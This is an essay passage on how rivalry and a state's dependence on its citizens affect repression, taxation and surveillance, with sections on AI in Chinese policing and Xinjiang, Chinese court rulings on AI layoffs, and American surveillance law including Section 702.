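Rivalry with the Soviet Union also helped the defenders of segregation. Briker and Driver, in *Brown and Red*, found that many of them sincerely believed integration was a communist project, and that this belief turned a regional cause into a national one. Governor Herman Talmadge of Georgia complained that the country was making policy to please Moscow and asked, "Who cares what the Reds say?" Katagiri, in *Black Freedom, White Resistance, and Red Menace*, writes that after *Brown v. Board of Education*, professional anti-communists from the North looked for new audiences in the South and worked with segregationist politicians there. The FBI also spied on civil rights leaders, partly on the grounds that communists might be influencing them.

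In 1949 the singer Paul Robeson said in Paris that it was unthinkable for black Americans to fight the Soviet Union on behalf of those who had oppressed them. Employers blacklisted him as a communist, although he apparently never joined the party. In 1950 the State Department cancelled his passport, which stopped him from criticising American racism abroad in person. A government that worries about foreign opinion can remove an injustice or silence the people who describe it, and the US government did both to some extent.

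### Conscription and taxes on the rich

*The Conscription of Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2010) argues that mass warfare did more to make governments tax the rich heavily than giving poorer people the vote, which many political scientists used to think was the cause. Their 2016 book, *Taxing the Rich*, develops the argument by comparing advanced economies that raised mass armies with others that did not. For example, Britain, Canada, France and the United States mobilised for the First World War, while the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden stayed out. *Taxation as Compensation*, Hemel's review of the book, reports the average top rates of income tax.

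| Countries | 1913 | 1920 | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilised for the First World War | 4% | 63% | 59 |
| Did not mobilise | 10% | 17% | 7 |

The gap between the two rises is 52 points, far too large for a general trend towards higher taxes to explain. The gap was smaller in the Second World War because rates started higher and countries that stayed out of the war also raised theirs. Extending the vote had no comparable effect. In 1900, top rates were lower on average in countries where all men could vote than in other countries, and Scheve and Stasavage found no significant increase in top rates in the ten years after a country gave all men the vote.

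Scheve and Stasavage attribute the wartime increases in taxes on the rich to changing ideas of fairness. Campaigners said that if the state could conscript young men, it should conscript wealth as well. Scheve and Stasavage classified the arguments that British members of parliament made about fair taxation. The share of arguments for taxing the rich to make up for some other inequality in government policy rose from under 6% before the war to 62% during it.

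Hemel suspects that bargaining power mattered more than rhetoric. Armies could move huge numbers of men by rail but could not yet deliver many explosives from a distance, so they needed infantry, and ordinary families could demand more in return for supplying it. Neither explanation accounts well for what happened after the wars. The top American income tax rate stayed above 90% for more than a decade after the Korean War, then fell to 70% just as the United States was sending more troops to Vietnam.

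The effect also varied between countries. In *War mobilization or war destruction?*, Haffert (2019) found that, among 20 developed economies, those whose factories and buildings were severely damaged raised taxes on the rich much less because they wanted private money for rebuilding. Dorr and Shin (2020) used data from up to 18 countries in *War, inequality, and taxation* and concluded that mass war raised these taxes only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it. Scheve said in Stanford News' *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs* that democracies responded much more than other states.

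Even so, heavier taxes on the rich only partly compensated for a burden that war had created, and millions of conscripts died before they could benefit. Scheve and Stasavage also think that smaller wars, such as those in Afghanistan and Iraq, do not lead to such taxes, so rivalry without mass mobilisation probably would not either.

### What the state needed

In both cases a government needed something it could not easily take by force. The US government needed the good opinion of foreigners, and the governments of 1914 needed willing soldiers and public support for the war. In the earlier condition for restraint, w × H > B + R, R is a loss against rivals. Here fairer treatment made the government stronger against its rivals, so R was negative. In the earlier example of surveillance of a minority, w × H was 5 and B was 10. The government would stop the surveillance if doing so gained it more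 than 5 against its rivals, even if the minority had gained no political influence.

People the state needs do not always get better treatment. The United States needed uranium miners in the 1950s but did not protect them. The Soviet Union mobilised more soldiers than any other country in the Second World War, yet its government was one of the most repressive of the century. People can bargain for better treatment only if they can refuse, organise or vote.

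### External threat and repression

Artabe, Chapa and colleagues (2023), in *External Threats, Capacity, and Repression*, studied countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich states, from 1980 to 2016. They scored how threatened each country was each year, using signs such as rivalries, territorial claims, neighbours' military spending and how long ago another state had last targeted it. They measured repression by political imprisonment, torture, disappearances and killings by the state. They compared each country with itself over time, so permanent differences between countries, such as culture, could not account for any link between threat and repression.

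They expected threats from rivals to affect repression in two opposing ways. A threat gives leaders an excuse to attack opponents and makes the public more likely to tolerate those attacks. It also pushes governments to improve their ability to raise taxes, which could reduce repression. Leaders who need taxes must pay more attention to taxpayers, and the revenue lets them train, supervise and pay the police properly.

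| Effect of one unit of threat | Change in repression score |
|---|---|
| Direct | +0.311 |
| Through stronger tax capacity | −0.020 |
| Total | about +0.29 |

An increase of one standard deviation in threat directly raised repression by a modest 14% of a standard deviation. The benefit from stronger tax capacity cancelled only about 6% of that direct harm. An offset this small can explain little of the weak or mixed results in earlier studies, although Artabe and colleagues suspect that the two opposing effects account for them.

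*Territorial revision and state repression* (Wright 2014) argues that democracies trying to gain territory abroad may repress groups at home that seem to oppose the conflict. *Domestic Political Consequences of International Rivalry* (Bak, Chávez and Rider 2020) argues that rivalry stirs up unrest and opposition to the government, contrary to the common belief that an outside enemy unites a country. This unrest and opposition would give rulers another reason to crack down.

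The results of Artabe and colleagues depend on whether they have accounted for everything else that affects both threat and repression. A brutal government may also provoke its neighbours, so repression may cause some of the threat. The results also concern the effect of facing a threat rather than of having a lead. A state far ahead of its rivals may have less to fear from them and, on this evidence, would then repress its people less.

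The evidence on threat only partly conflicts with the evidence on taxes and desegregation. Scheve and Stasavage studied tax rates in rich countries, while Artabe and colleagues studied torture and killing in poorer ones, and a government can be fairer in one respect and harsher in another. During the Second World War, the United States raised its top tax rate above 90% and interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent. Rivalry seems to help people whose support a government needs and to hurt people it suspects of sympathising with the enemy. The evidence conflicts on the overall effect, which was clearly harmful in developing countries. There is no comparable estimate for rich democracies, and the American record of the 1950s includes many examples of both benefit and harm.

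### Would AI make rulers less dependent on citizens?

If governments treat people better when they need them, a technology that replaces people could remove their reason to do so. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare AI to oil. A government that relies on oil revenue gains little by educating its people or keeping them content, and many oil-rich states have repressive rulers and poor public services. Artabe and colleagues also cite research finding that leaders who relied more on taxes were less likely to repress. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a similar effect on a larger scale. As AI does more of the work, governments and companies would get their income from it instead of from workers, and would have less reason to invest in people.

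*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument beyond money. States also need officials to run them and soldiers and police to enforce their decisions, and these people can refuse. The Moscow coup of August 1991 failed partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament. An automated force would obey whoever controlled it, unless its designers had built it to refuse some orders. States could come to rely on such forces without any ruler planning it, because a state that keeps people in jobs that AI does better will fall behind its rivals. Competition in AI would therefore reward governments for needing fewer people, unlike the competition of 1914, which made them call up more.

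The decline of the mass army is a partial test of the bargaining argument. Missiles and aircraft reduced the need for infantry, and the United States ended conscription in 1973. Top tax rates fell in the following decades, as the argument would predict, but Americans kept the vote and their access to the courts. The test is partial because the economy still needed nearly everyone's work.

One reply to Drago and Laine is that votes and courts do not depend on labour. Retired people do little paid work, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them because they vote, and a judge can rule in favour of someone who has never had a job. Drago and Laine answer that laws and institutions would not last long on their own if powerful people gained by weakening them. *The Intelligence Curse* therefore recommends not only strengthening democratic institutions but also developing AI that assists workers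 instead of replacing them, and spreading control of it widely. The tax evidence partly supports them, since the vote alone did little to raise taxes on the rich. But democracies responded more strongly to war than other states did, so the vote seems to have helped people use the bargaining power they had.

Norway is the usual counterexample to the oil comparison because it found large oil reserves in 1969 and remained a democracy. It saves its oil revenue in a public fund and aims to spend only the expected return. Norway already had competitive elections and independent courts when the money arrived, which suggests that AI would do less harm where such institutions are already strong than under an authoritarian government. But most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes, and the army still conscripts, so Norway is weaker evidence about a state that could do without its citizens' labour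 and military service.

The argument is a forecast that depends on how far and how fast AI replaces people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios, points out that these scenarios assume AI will progress without interruption while people lose their influence. That assumption is open to doubt because political disorder could interrupt the supply of chips, electricity and investment needed to build AI.

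AI would also do less to remove the motive Dudziak describes, because a government that needs few workers or soldiers may still need allies. In 1947, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, Truman's civil rights committee warned that the country was "not so strong" that it could ignore what the world thought of its record. A government that expected AI to give it a much larger lead might decide that it could ignore world opinion.

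## China's use of AI in policing and its limits on AI layoffs

Police in China buy more facial-recognition software after local protests. The software seems to make protests rarer, and the companies that supply it become more competitive. If the Chinese government limited this surveillance, it might lose some control over its citizens and some of its advantage over other countries. It has limited several other uses of AI, mostly by companies. In 2025 and 2026, for example, arbitrators and judges ruled that employers could not dismiss people simply because AI could do their jobs.

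### What police bought after protests

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched reports of unrest in China with government contracts. The researchers used a global database of news reports to find 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. Among nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, they identified 28,023 that police and other security agencies had signed with facial-recognition companies.

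They compared each prefecture, a level of government below the province, with itself over time, as Artabe and colleagues did with countries. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varied), security agencies' purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, so the police were probably buying in response to it.

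A local economic shock, for example, could still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which can affect whether people protest but should not otherwise affect orders for software. An algorithm searched 18 weather measures for combinations that predicted unrest in a prefecture on days with unrest elsewhere in China. When they counted only this predicted unrest, the effect on purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38. Weather by itself did not predict purchases, which supports the method.

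The police also bought more high-resolution cameras. They hired fewer officers after buying the software, and more of those they hired worked at desks. This is a small example of a government needing fewer people to enforce its orders.

### Did the software prevent protests?

Beraja and colleagues tested whether the kinds of weather that usually lead to unrest had less effect where the police already had more facial recognition software. They did this because police buy the most software where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might suggest that it causes protests.

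| Facial recognition that security agencies had already bought | Rise in unrest when the weather became one standard deviation more favourable to it |
|---|---|
| Average amount | 0.92 |
| One standard deviation above average | 0.69 |

The extra software reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter. Software and cameras together reduced it by at least half, while cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools had no significant effect either, so the result is not just a sign that places with modern administrations are calmer.

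This part of the study is less certain than the part on purchases, which relied on weather that was close to random. Police chose where to buy the software, and a local government that buys it after a protest may also recruit informers or quietly pay off the protesters. Police hiring and the promotion prospects of local leaders did not explain the result, but informers and quiet payments are harder to rule out because they leave few records. The estimate is also imprecise, and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance in two of its four versions.

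A count of protests also cannot show why people stayed at home. They may have been satisfied, or afraid that a camera would identify them. The data do not include wrongful arrests. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

### How police contracts helped the suppliers

Companies that won their first security contract after local unrest registered about ten more software products over the next two years, about five of them for commercial customers such as shops. The average company had registered 22 products before its first contract.

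These companies might have done well anyway, or gained useful political connections. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared them with companies whose first contract came from a different kind of government agency in a place with similar unrest. The security contractors still produced almost ten more products. Adjusting for company size and contract value reduced the difference to four, which was no longer statistically significant, though it stayed significant in the version of the analysis that used the weather. Beraja and colleagues think this adjustment removes too much, because money is one of the ways a contract helps. Police contracts do seem to have helped, but it is uncertain how much more they helped than other government contracts did.

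Security contractors were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting, which roughly tripled their chances. This estimate is based on few cases, since the 7,837 companies in the study made only 176 export deals in total. Chinese companies were competitive, holding the top four places in an American government ranking of facial-recognition accuracy when the study came out.

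Three of the economists had already proposed a reason in *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State*. A company that works for the police can train its software on police video and use what it learns in commercial products. Companies whose contracts gave them more of this data went on to write more commercial software than those that got less.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023) found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy facial recognition from China, especially in years of unrest. American AI exports did not follow this pattern. The buyers' political institutions also tended to weaken at about the same time, though the technology may not have been the cause. A ruler planning a crackdown might both buy the technology and weaken the courts.

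Surveillance can also make companies less competitive. In October 2019 the United States restricted exports to several of China's best-known AI companies, including Hikvision and SenseTime, because of their role in repression in Xinjiang, in the north-west. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) argues that surveillance data can help AI research while censorship can hinder it. Under a Chinese standard issued in 2025, developers of language models should reject any source of training data that is more than 5% "illegal or undesirable", and test each model with questions covering 31 kinds of risk, many of them political. These checks take time and exclude data that American developers can use freely. The Chinese government is willing to give up some competitiveness when a product might weaken its control.

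### The Integrated Joint Operations Platform

The best-documented Chinese surveillance system is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. A state-owned military contractor built it, and police were using it by 2017. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch obtained the phone app that officials used with the platform and had a German security company reverse-engineer it. The researchers could not log in or see the central system, but the app's code showed what officials had to record and investigate.

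The platform combined information from many sources:

- street cameras, some of which could recognise faces
- devices that identified nearby phones and computers
- police checkpoints and visitor records at housing estates and schools
- electricity use, visits to petrol stations and parcel deliveries
- interviews at home, where officials asked about matters such as relatives abroad

The policing system tracked the movements of people's phones, identity cards and vehicles. It flagged people who used someone else's phone, consumed unusual amounts of electricity, or left their registered area without permission. Officials also had to look out for people who gave money to mosques, seldom talked to their neighbours or avoided using their front door. The app treated 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. A person could also come under investigation because a relative had a new phone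 number.

Human Rights Watch found that much of the platform seemed to follow simple rules. For example, if someone drove a car registered to another person, the app prompted officials to investigate. The platform was therefore less sophisticated than official publicity suggested. Its power came from the amount of data it collected and the people who acted on that data, including some 200,000 officials sent to visit homes. Early versions misclassified people, but the police had orders to act on the results anyway.

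Inkyfada's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2019) is a translation of a leaked police document. It records that the platform flagged 24,412 people in four prefectures in southern Xinjiang from 19 to 25 June 2017.

| What happened to them | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| Not detained for the time being | 5,508 | 23% |
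| Put under "preventative surveillance" | 2,096 | 9% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 3% |

These categories leave out 419 people. The Irish Times' *China Cables* reported that the authorities thought almost everyone the system had flagged deserved detention or internment. The figures support a slightly weaker claim, since officials locked up two-thirds of the people flagged, or 87% excluding the 5,508. Some people had moved or died, and some phones were registered under false names.

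The bulletin also listed public officials and university students as "difficult to handle". Officials without a confirmed offence could clear up the matter with their employer and sign a guarantee, and students were to receive "criticism and education guidance". According to Inkyfada's *China Cables IJOP Daily Bulletin 20* (2019), investigators were to send other people to "concentrated training" in a camp if they could not rule out suspicions of terrorism, and then continue checking.

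### The government's justification

Chinese officials say they are fighting separatism, terrorism and extremism. Xinjiang has suffered deadly attacks, including a market bombing in its capital, Urumqi, that killed 39 people in May 2014. In 2019 the government said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in the region since 2014. Beijing called the leaked documents "pure fabrication", according to ICIJ, the journalists' network that led their publication. The Chinese embassy in London said that Xinjiang had no detention camps, only vocational centres to prevent terrorism.

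A government has good reason to look for people planning bombings, but Human Rights Watch found that many, and perhaps most, of the behaviours on the platform's list had no clear connection to terrorism. If the bulletin is genuine, officials in four prefectures sent more people to the centres in one week than the government said it had arrested as terrorists across Xinjiang in five years. The regional government said in December 2019 that everyone in the centres had graduated. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity, which Beijing denies.

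Officials created the Xinjiang platform to control a minority at home, before Washington began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips, so rivalry with the United States does not explain it well. The benefit at home (B in the earlier condition for restraint) would probably have been enough to keep the platform running even if China had had no rivals. The commercial gains described in *AI-tocracy* would make it more expensive to stop.

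### Language models in censorship, policing and the courts

*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, examines how Chinese authorities use newer AI systems. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, funded the work. Much of the evidence is procurement notices and police announcements. Ryan and colleagues warn that both officials and suppliers have reasons to exaggerate, so the announcements are better evidence of what the government wants than of how well the systems work.

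AI now does much of China's online censorship and can delete banned posts within seconds. Ryan and colleagues studied more than 100 job advertisements for censors and found that companies still need people to catch satire and coded language. Chinese law makes internet companies censor their own users, so demand for political control again supports a commercial industry. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell their censorship tools to smaller companies that need a cheap way to comply.

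Chatbots also censor. Ryan and colleagues showed several models 200 politically sensitive images. When asked in Chinese about a photograph of a protest over the treatment of Uyghurs, Alibaba's model Qwen described a rally with "politically biased content" and repeated official positions. When asked in English, it mentioned international concern about surveillance and restrictions on religion.

Most commercial models handle Uyghur and Tibetan badly because the market is too small to justify the expense. The Chinese government is paying to develop models that can read these languages so that it can monitor what people write and say in them.

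In 2025 many police forces announced that they had adopted language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Police in Weiyuan county, in Gansu province, said their system could analyse suspects' movements and the features of vehicles. Ryan and colleagues think such uses are still at an early stage, and that language models will mainly help police sort through data they already collect. Using older tools, police had already traced some demonstrators who covered their faces at the 2022 protests against Covid lockdowns, and had visited them at home.

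In the courts, AI strengthens prosecutors, who already win nearly every case. Ryan and colleagues report that only 418 people were acquitted nationwide in 2024. Shanghai's 206 System, launched in 2019, reviews evidence and assesses how dangerous a suspect is. Two academics with access to its records found that it used more than 50 variables, including a suspect's job, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants the result but not how the system had reached it.

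Shanghai prosecutors have since added language models that recommend whether to prosecute and what sentence to seek. A prosecutor who prefers probation when the model recommends prison must explain why and get approval. Overworked prosecutors therefore have a reason to agree with the model, even though they formally make the decision.

China's Politburo endorsed the use of AI to govern the internet at a meeting in November 2025, according to European Values' *China Cyberspace Powered by AI*. In CIVICUS's *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), Fergus Ryan argues that the state goes beyond deleting posts and also uses AI to create a false picture of events.

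### Rules on facial recognition

In March 2025 China's internet regulator and its Ministry of Public Security issued national rules on facial recognition, which took effect on 1 June. A company must have a specific and necessary purpose for scanning faces. If it relies on consent, it must ask for that consent separately. It must also normally offer another way to prove identity. The rules ban facial recognition equipment in private spaces such as hotel rooms, changing rooms and toilets. Organisations that hold the face data of 100,000 people or more must register with the authorities.

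The rules respond to complaints from customers. In 2019 Guo Bing, a law lecturer, sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou that wanted to scan season-ticket holders' faces, and the courts eventually ordered it to delete his data. By then hotels, housing estates and some public toilets were using facial recognition.

The state has much more freedom. Anyone may install facial-recognition equipment in a public place if public security requires it and a clear sign is posted. Under China's 2021 privacy law, government bodies can process personal data for their legal duties without consent, though they may collect no more than those duties require. But the police helped write the facial-recognition rules, and someone who objects to police surveillance has no independent court to turn to.

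The 2025 rules also exempt research and the training of algorithms. Shops must justify scanning their customers, but developers can use faces to improve their software without following these rules, though the general privacy law still applies. Beijing thus protected consumers from a common nuisance while sparing its AI companies much of the potential burden.

### Delivery riders and their algorithms

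China's food-delivery platforms use algorithms to assign orders, set delivery times and calculate pay. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* caused a national outcry when it reported that these systems kept shortening delivery times, which led riders to run red lights and drive against traffic to avoid penalties.

In July 2021 the government told delivery platforms not to judge riders by the strictest standard their algorithms could produce. Rules on recommendation algorithms that followed in March 2022 require companies that manage work by algorithm to protect workers' pay and rest. Ryan and colleagues list these rules among those that make companies remove content that "subverts state power". After regulators began another campaign in late 2024, Meituan, the largest platform, said it would phase out fines for late deliveries.

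The government did not want riders to press these demands themselves. In February 2021 police detained Chen Guojiang, who had called for strikes and ran a network that helped riders. He spent nearly a year in custody. Riders gained some protection from the algorithms but no independent organisation to defend it, because China allows only one official trade union federation.

### Court rulings on dismissals

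Chinese employers usually need a legal reason to dismiss someone. One permitted reason is a "major change in objective circumstances" that makes the employment contract impossible to carry out, if the two sides cannot agree on new terms. Several companies have argued that the arrival of AI is such a change.

In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised the case of a worker surnamed Liu, who had collected map data by hand until the company automated the work and closed the department. The arbitrators ruled that the company could not treat its own business decision to adopt AI as an unavoidable change. It should have tried to retrain Liu or find another suitable job.

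A Hangzhou court reached a similar result in a case publicised in April 2026. A quality-control supervisor surnamed Zhou earned 25,000 yuan a month (about $3,500). When AI took over much of the work, the company offered Zhou another job at 15,000 yuan, then dismissed Zhou for refusing it. The court held that the dismissal was unlawful and that a job with a 40% pay cut was not a reasonable offer.

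These rulings make AI layoffs more expensive without banning them. A lawful dismissal for changed circumstances costs about one month's pay for each year of service, plus a month's pay if the company gives no notice. An unlawful dismissal costs two months' pay per year, unless the worker asks for the job back. For someone who has earned 20,000 yuan a month for ten years, compensation rises from about 220,000 yuan to 400,000. A company may still go ahead with the layoff if it expects AI to save it more than the difference.

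Employers can also let fixed-term contracts expire, stop hiring, or persuade people to resign. China's labour law explicitly allows large layoffs after a "major technological innovation", if the company has first tried to change its workers' contracts, consulted the workers and reported its plan to the authorities. Chinese court decisions do not bind judges in later cases, although lower courts pay attention to the cases that officials publicise.

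At the same time, the government is pushing companies to adopt AI. In August 2025 it set targets of more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (Pak, 2026) reports that workers remain vulnerable because top leaders want rapid adoption while the economy is weak. In January 2026 the labour ministry promised to prepare a policy on AI and employment. In May, as AI lawsuits multiplied, the State Council, China's cabinet, said it was working on "comprehensive legislation", according to *Surge in AI-related court cases* (Zhang, 2026).

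American workers have less protection of this kind. Most private employers in the United States can dismiss someone because AI is cheaper, although large companies must usually give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require large companies and federal agencies to report every quarter how many jobs they had cut because of AI. The bill would give the public better information but would not stop any dismissals. American workers can, however, form independent unions and vote against a government that ignores them.

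### Does Beijing limit only companies?

These rules suggest that Beijing limits companies' use of AI when it might cause unrest but leaves its own agencies free. The treatment of delivery riders fits this well, since the government restrained the algorithms and detained the organiser. The dismissal rulings fit too, because millions of unemployed office workers would be a political danger. Making employers pay more costs the state almost nothing, and it does little to weaken China against its rivals because companies can still adopt AI.

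The strongest exception comes from Zhengzhou, where in June 2022 officials misused the phone app that controlled people's movements during the pandemic. They gave red codes, which meant quarantine, to 1,317 people who had lost access to their savings at rural banks, many of whom were planning to protest. After a national outcry, the authorities punished five officials. This was a limit on the state's use of a tool to prevent a protest. But the punishments were mild, and the national leadership had its own reason to act, because the abuse had damaged public trust in a system it needed.

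The courts are another exception. In 2022 the Supreme People's Court ordered every court to develop AI by 2025 but said that AI must never decide a case. This limit applies to the state itself, but Shanghai's rule for prosecutors shows how weak it could become in practice. Regulations in force since April 2025 restrict where anyone may install public video cameras and require officials to follow legal procedures when they obtain footage, though police can satisfy these procedures fairly easily.

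Beijing has also restrained companies where unrest was unlikely, as in the case of face scans at a wildlife park. Consumer complaints can be enough to prompt action when the government gives up little by responding and can take credit for it.

The government sometimes accepts a risk of unrest to stay competitive. In 2024 taxi drivers in Wuhan complained that Baidu's driverless cars were taking their customers, but the city let the service expand. China hopes to lead the world in driverless cars, and stopping them would have hurt its competitiveness more than a larger severance payment for an office worker would.

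Beijing therefore occasionally limits its own agencies, but mainly when local officials embarrass the national leadership or when a limit barely affects its power. There is no comparable case of it giving up a surveillance tool because the tool harmed an unpopular minority. Chinese companies were among the world leaders in facial recognition while police expanded its use in Xinjiang, and this lead did not make the government more careful with the technology.

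## American limits on domestic surveillance and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Unlike people in China, Americans can vote out a government that spies on them, and independent judges can order it to stop. Congress cut back the government's surveillance powers after scandals in the 1970s and again in 2015. In June 2026 it let one of the most important remaining powers lapse, though partly because of a quarrel over an appointment. That year, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, an American AI developer, after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

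### The Church Committee and the 1978 Act

In 1971 burglars stole files from a small FBI office in Pennsylvania and mailed copies to newspapers. The files led reporters to COINTELPRO, a secret programme that the bureau had started in 1956 to disrupt political groups it considered subversive. After newspapers reported that the CIA had also spied on Americans, the Senate created a committee in 1975 under Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho. The Church Committee found that:

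- FBI headquarters held more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files
- the CIA had opened nearly 250,000 letters
- the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had obtained copies of millions of private telegrams
- in 1964 the FBI had sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself

The NSA had developed its technology mainly to listen to the Soviet Union and other foreign countries. Church accepted that the United States needed it abroad, but warned in a television interview that it "at any time could be turned around on the American people".

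The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 required the government to get an order from a new secret court before wiretapping people in the United States for foreign intelligence. A judge had to find probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent, and an American generally counted as an agent only if their activities involved a crime. The Senate passed its version 95 to 1 during the Cold War.

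Congress gave up little advantage over Moscow by passing FISA, because the law did not restrict spying abroad and made it easier to tap lines that only foreign governments used. A court order under FISA also protected officials and telephone companies from the lawsuits they feared. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1972 that the government needed a warrant to wiretap purely domestic groups, but had not said what it needed for foreign agents.

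Members of Congress also had a personal interest in limiting surveillance. President Nixon's aides had arranged the bugging of the Democratic Party's offices, and records released in 2013 show that the NSA had put Church himself on a watch list. The w in the earlier condition for restraint was unusually high because the people voting on the limit were among the likely victims.

### Looser rules after 2001 and a reform in 2015

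After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush let the NSA intercept some Americans' international calls and emails without court orders. The *New York Times* revealed this in 2005. In 2008 Congress responded by changing the law to permit much of what the NSA had been doing.

The NSA was also collecting records of almost every American phone call, including the numbers and the call's length but not what people said. Edward Snowden, a contractor, exposed the programme in 2013. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, found no terrorism investigation in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised the collection, and Congress ended it a few weeks later. Under the new law, phone companies kept the records and the NSA could ask for specific ones. By 2019 the agency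 had stopped asking for them.

American technology companies had lobbied for the reform because they feared losing foreign customers, much as the State Department had worried about what foreigners thought of segregation. But the government had again given up a tool it hardly needed. In January 2025 President Trump removed the watchdog's three Democratic members, which left it with too few members to do most of its work.

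### How Section 702 collects Americans' messages

The 2008 law added Section 702 to FISA. Governments of both parties have defended it fiercely because it produces a great deal of intelligence. By the government's count, about 60% of the items in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2023 drew on it. It works in four steps:

1. Once a year, the government asks the FISA court to approve the kinds of intelligence it wants and its rules for choosing targets and handling their messages. The court does not approve individual targets.
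2. Analysts choose foreigners outside the United States who they think have useful information. There were about 292,000 targets in 2024.
3. American internet and telephone companies hand over the targets' messages.
4. Some of those messages are to or from Americans. The government stores them with the rest, and the FBI can search them for an American's name or email address without a warrant.

Surveillance under Section 702 depends on an American technological lead. Because people all over the world use American email and cloud services, the NSA can access their messages from inside the United States. Few rivals have a comparable advantage, so limiting Section 702 could weaken the country more than ending the phone records programme did.

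The FBI has misused its access. A court opinion released in 2023 described improper searches for 133 people arrested around the time of the racial justice protests of 2020, and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The bureau has since tightened its rules, and its searches for Americans' information fell from about 3 million in the year to November 2021 to 5,518 in the year to November 2024. One hacking investigation accounted for well over half of the earlier total.

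Critics want the FBI to get a warrant before it reads an American's messages in a database the government has collected. The FBI would need a warrant to demand the same emails from the American's email provider, and critics think it should not be able to avoid that requirement by searching the database. The government replies that it collected the messages lawfully. It also says that agents often search early in an investigation, before they have enough evidence for a warrant, and sometimes search to find out whether an American is the victim of foreign hackers.

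In April 2024 a proposal to require a warrant for searching Americans' communications collected under Section 702 failed in the House on a 212 to 212 vote. Congress then renewed Section 702 for two years. In a ruling released in January 2025, a federal judge in Brooklyn held that the Constitution generally requires a warrant for these searches, but the ruling did not bind other courts.

### The votes of June 2026

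When the two years ran out, Congress could not agree on a long renewal and kept postponing the expiry instead. *The 702 Ultimatum* (Guariglia, 2026) criticized the postponements on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for a warrant requirement. Trump then chose Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte ran the federal housing finance agency and had used that job to accuse several of Trump's opponents of mortgage fraud.

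On 11 June the House rejected an extension of Section 702 that would have lasted only until early July, according to CBS News' *House to take up last-minute extension of key FISA spy power*. The vote was 198 to 218. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reports that seven Democrats voted for the extension and 19 Republicans voted against it. Section 702 lapsed at midnight on 12 June.

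Concern for privacy explains why Congress was relying on short extensions and why some Republicans did not support the bill. Thomas Massie of Kentucky, for example, objected to the FBI not needing a warrant. If the 19 Republicans who did not support the bill had done so, it would have had a majority of 217 to 199.

The quarrel over Pulte explains the Democratic votes much better. In April 2024, 147 House Democrats voted to renew Section 702 without a warrant requirement. Their views on privacy probably did not change enough in two years to reduce that number to seven. Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, said talks could not resume until Trump reversed the appointment. Without the quarrel, the extension would almost certainly have passed, since it needed only 11 members to change sides.

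But the quarrel was partly about rights. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a strong supporter of Section 702, pointed out that Pulte could in theory search for information about Americans. He called this "a machine gun in the hand of a 5-year-old". Many Democrats had been willing to leave the power unchecked as long as they trusted the people who held it.

The lapse may not have stopped any collection. The FISA court had approved the programme in March for another year, and some lawyers think that approval lets it continue without the statute. Himes said no court had tested the theory. Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, guessed that collection would go on. Rick Crawford, who chairs the Intelligence Committee, was less sure, because companies had lost the statute's legal protection for handing over messages.

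Section 702 was still expired in mid-November, according to Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, wanted to renew it by attaching it to the annual defence bill before the new Congress met in January. Democrats had just won the midterm elections, and Himes, a Democrat, said that if Congress waited, "it's going to be a very different 702". Senator Mark Warner, another Democrat, was also pressing for an early renewal, according to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Himes and Warner were trying to act before their own party's newly elected members could add protections for Americans.

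### Data that agencies can buy

FISA covers wiretaps and messages but not the purchase of personal data. Many phone apps record where their users go, and companies known as data brokers buy these records, combine them with others and sell them. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. Government lawyers have said the ruling does not apply when an agency buys similar data on the open market. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 to ban such purchases without a court order, but the Senate never voted on the bill.

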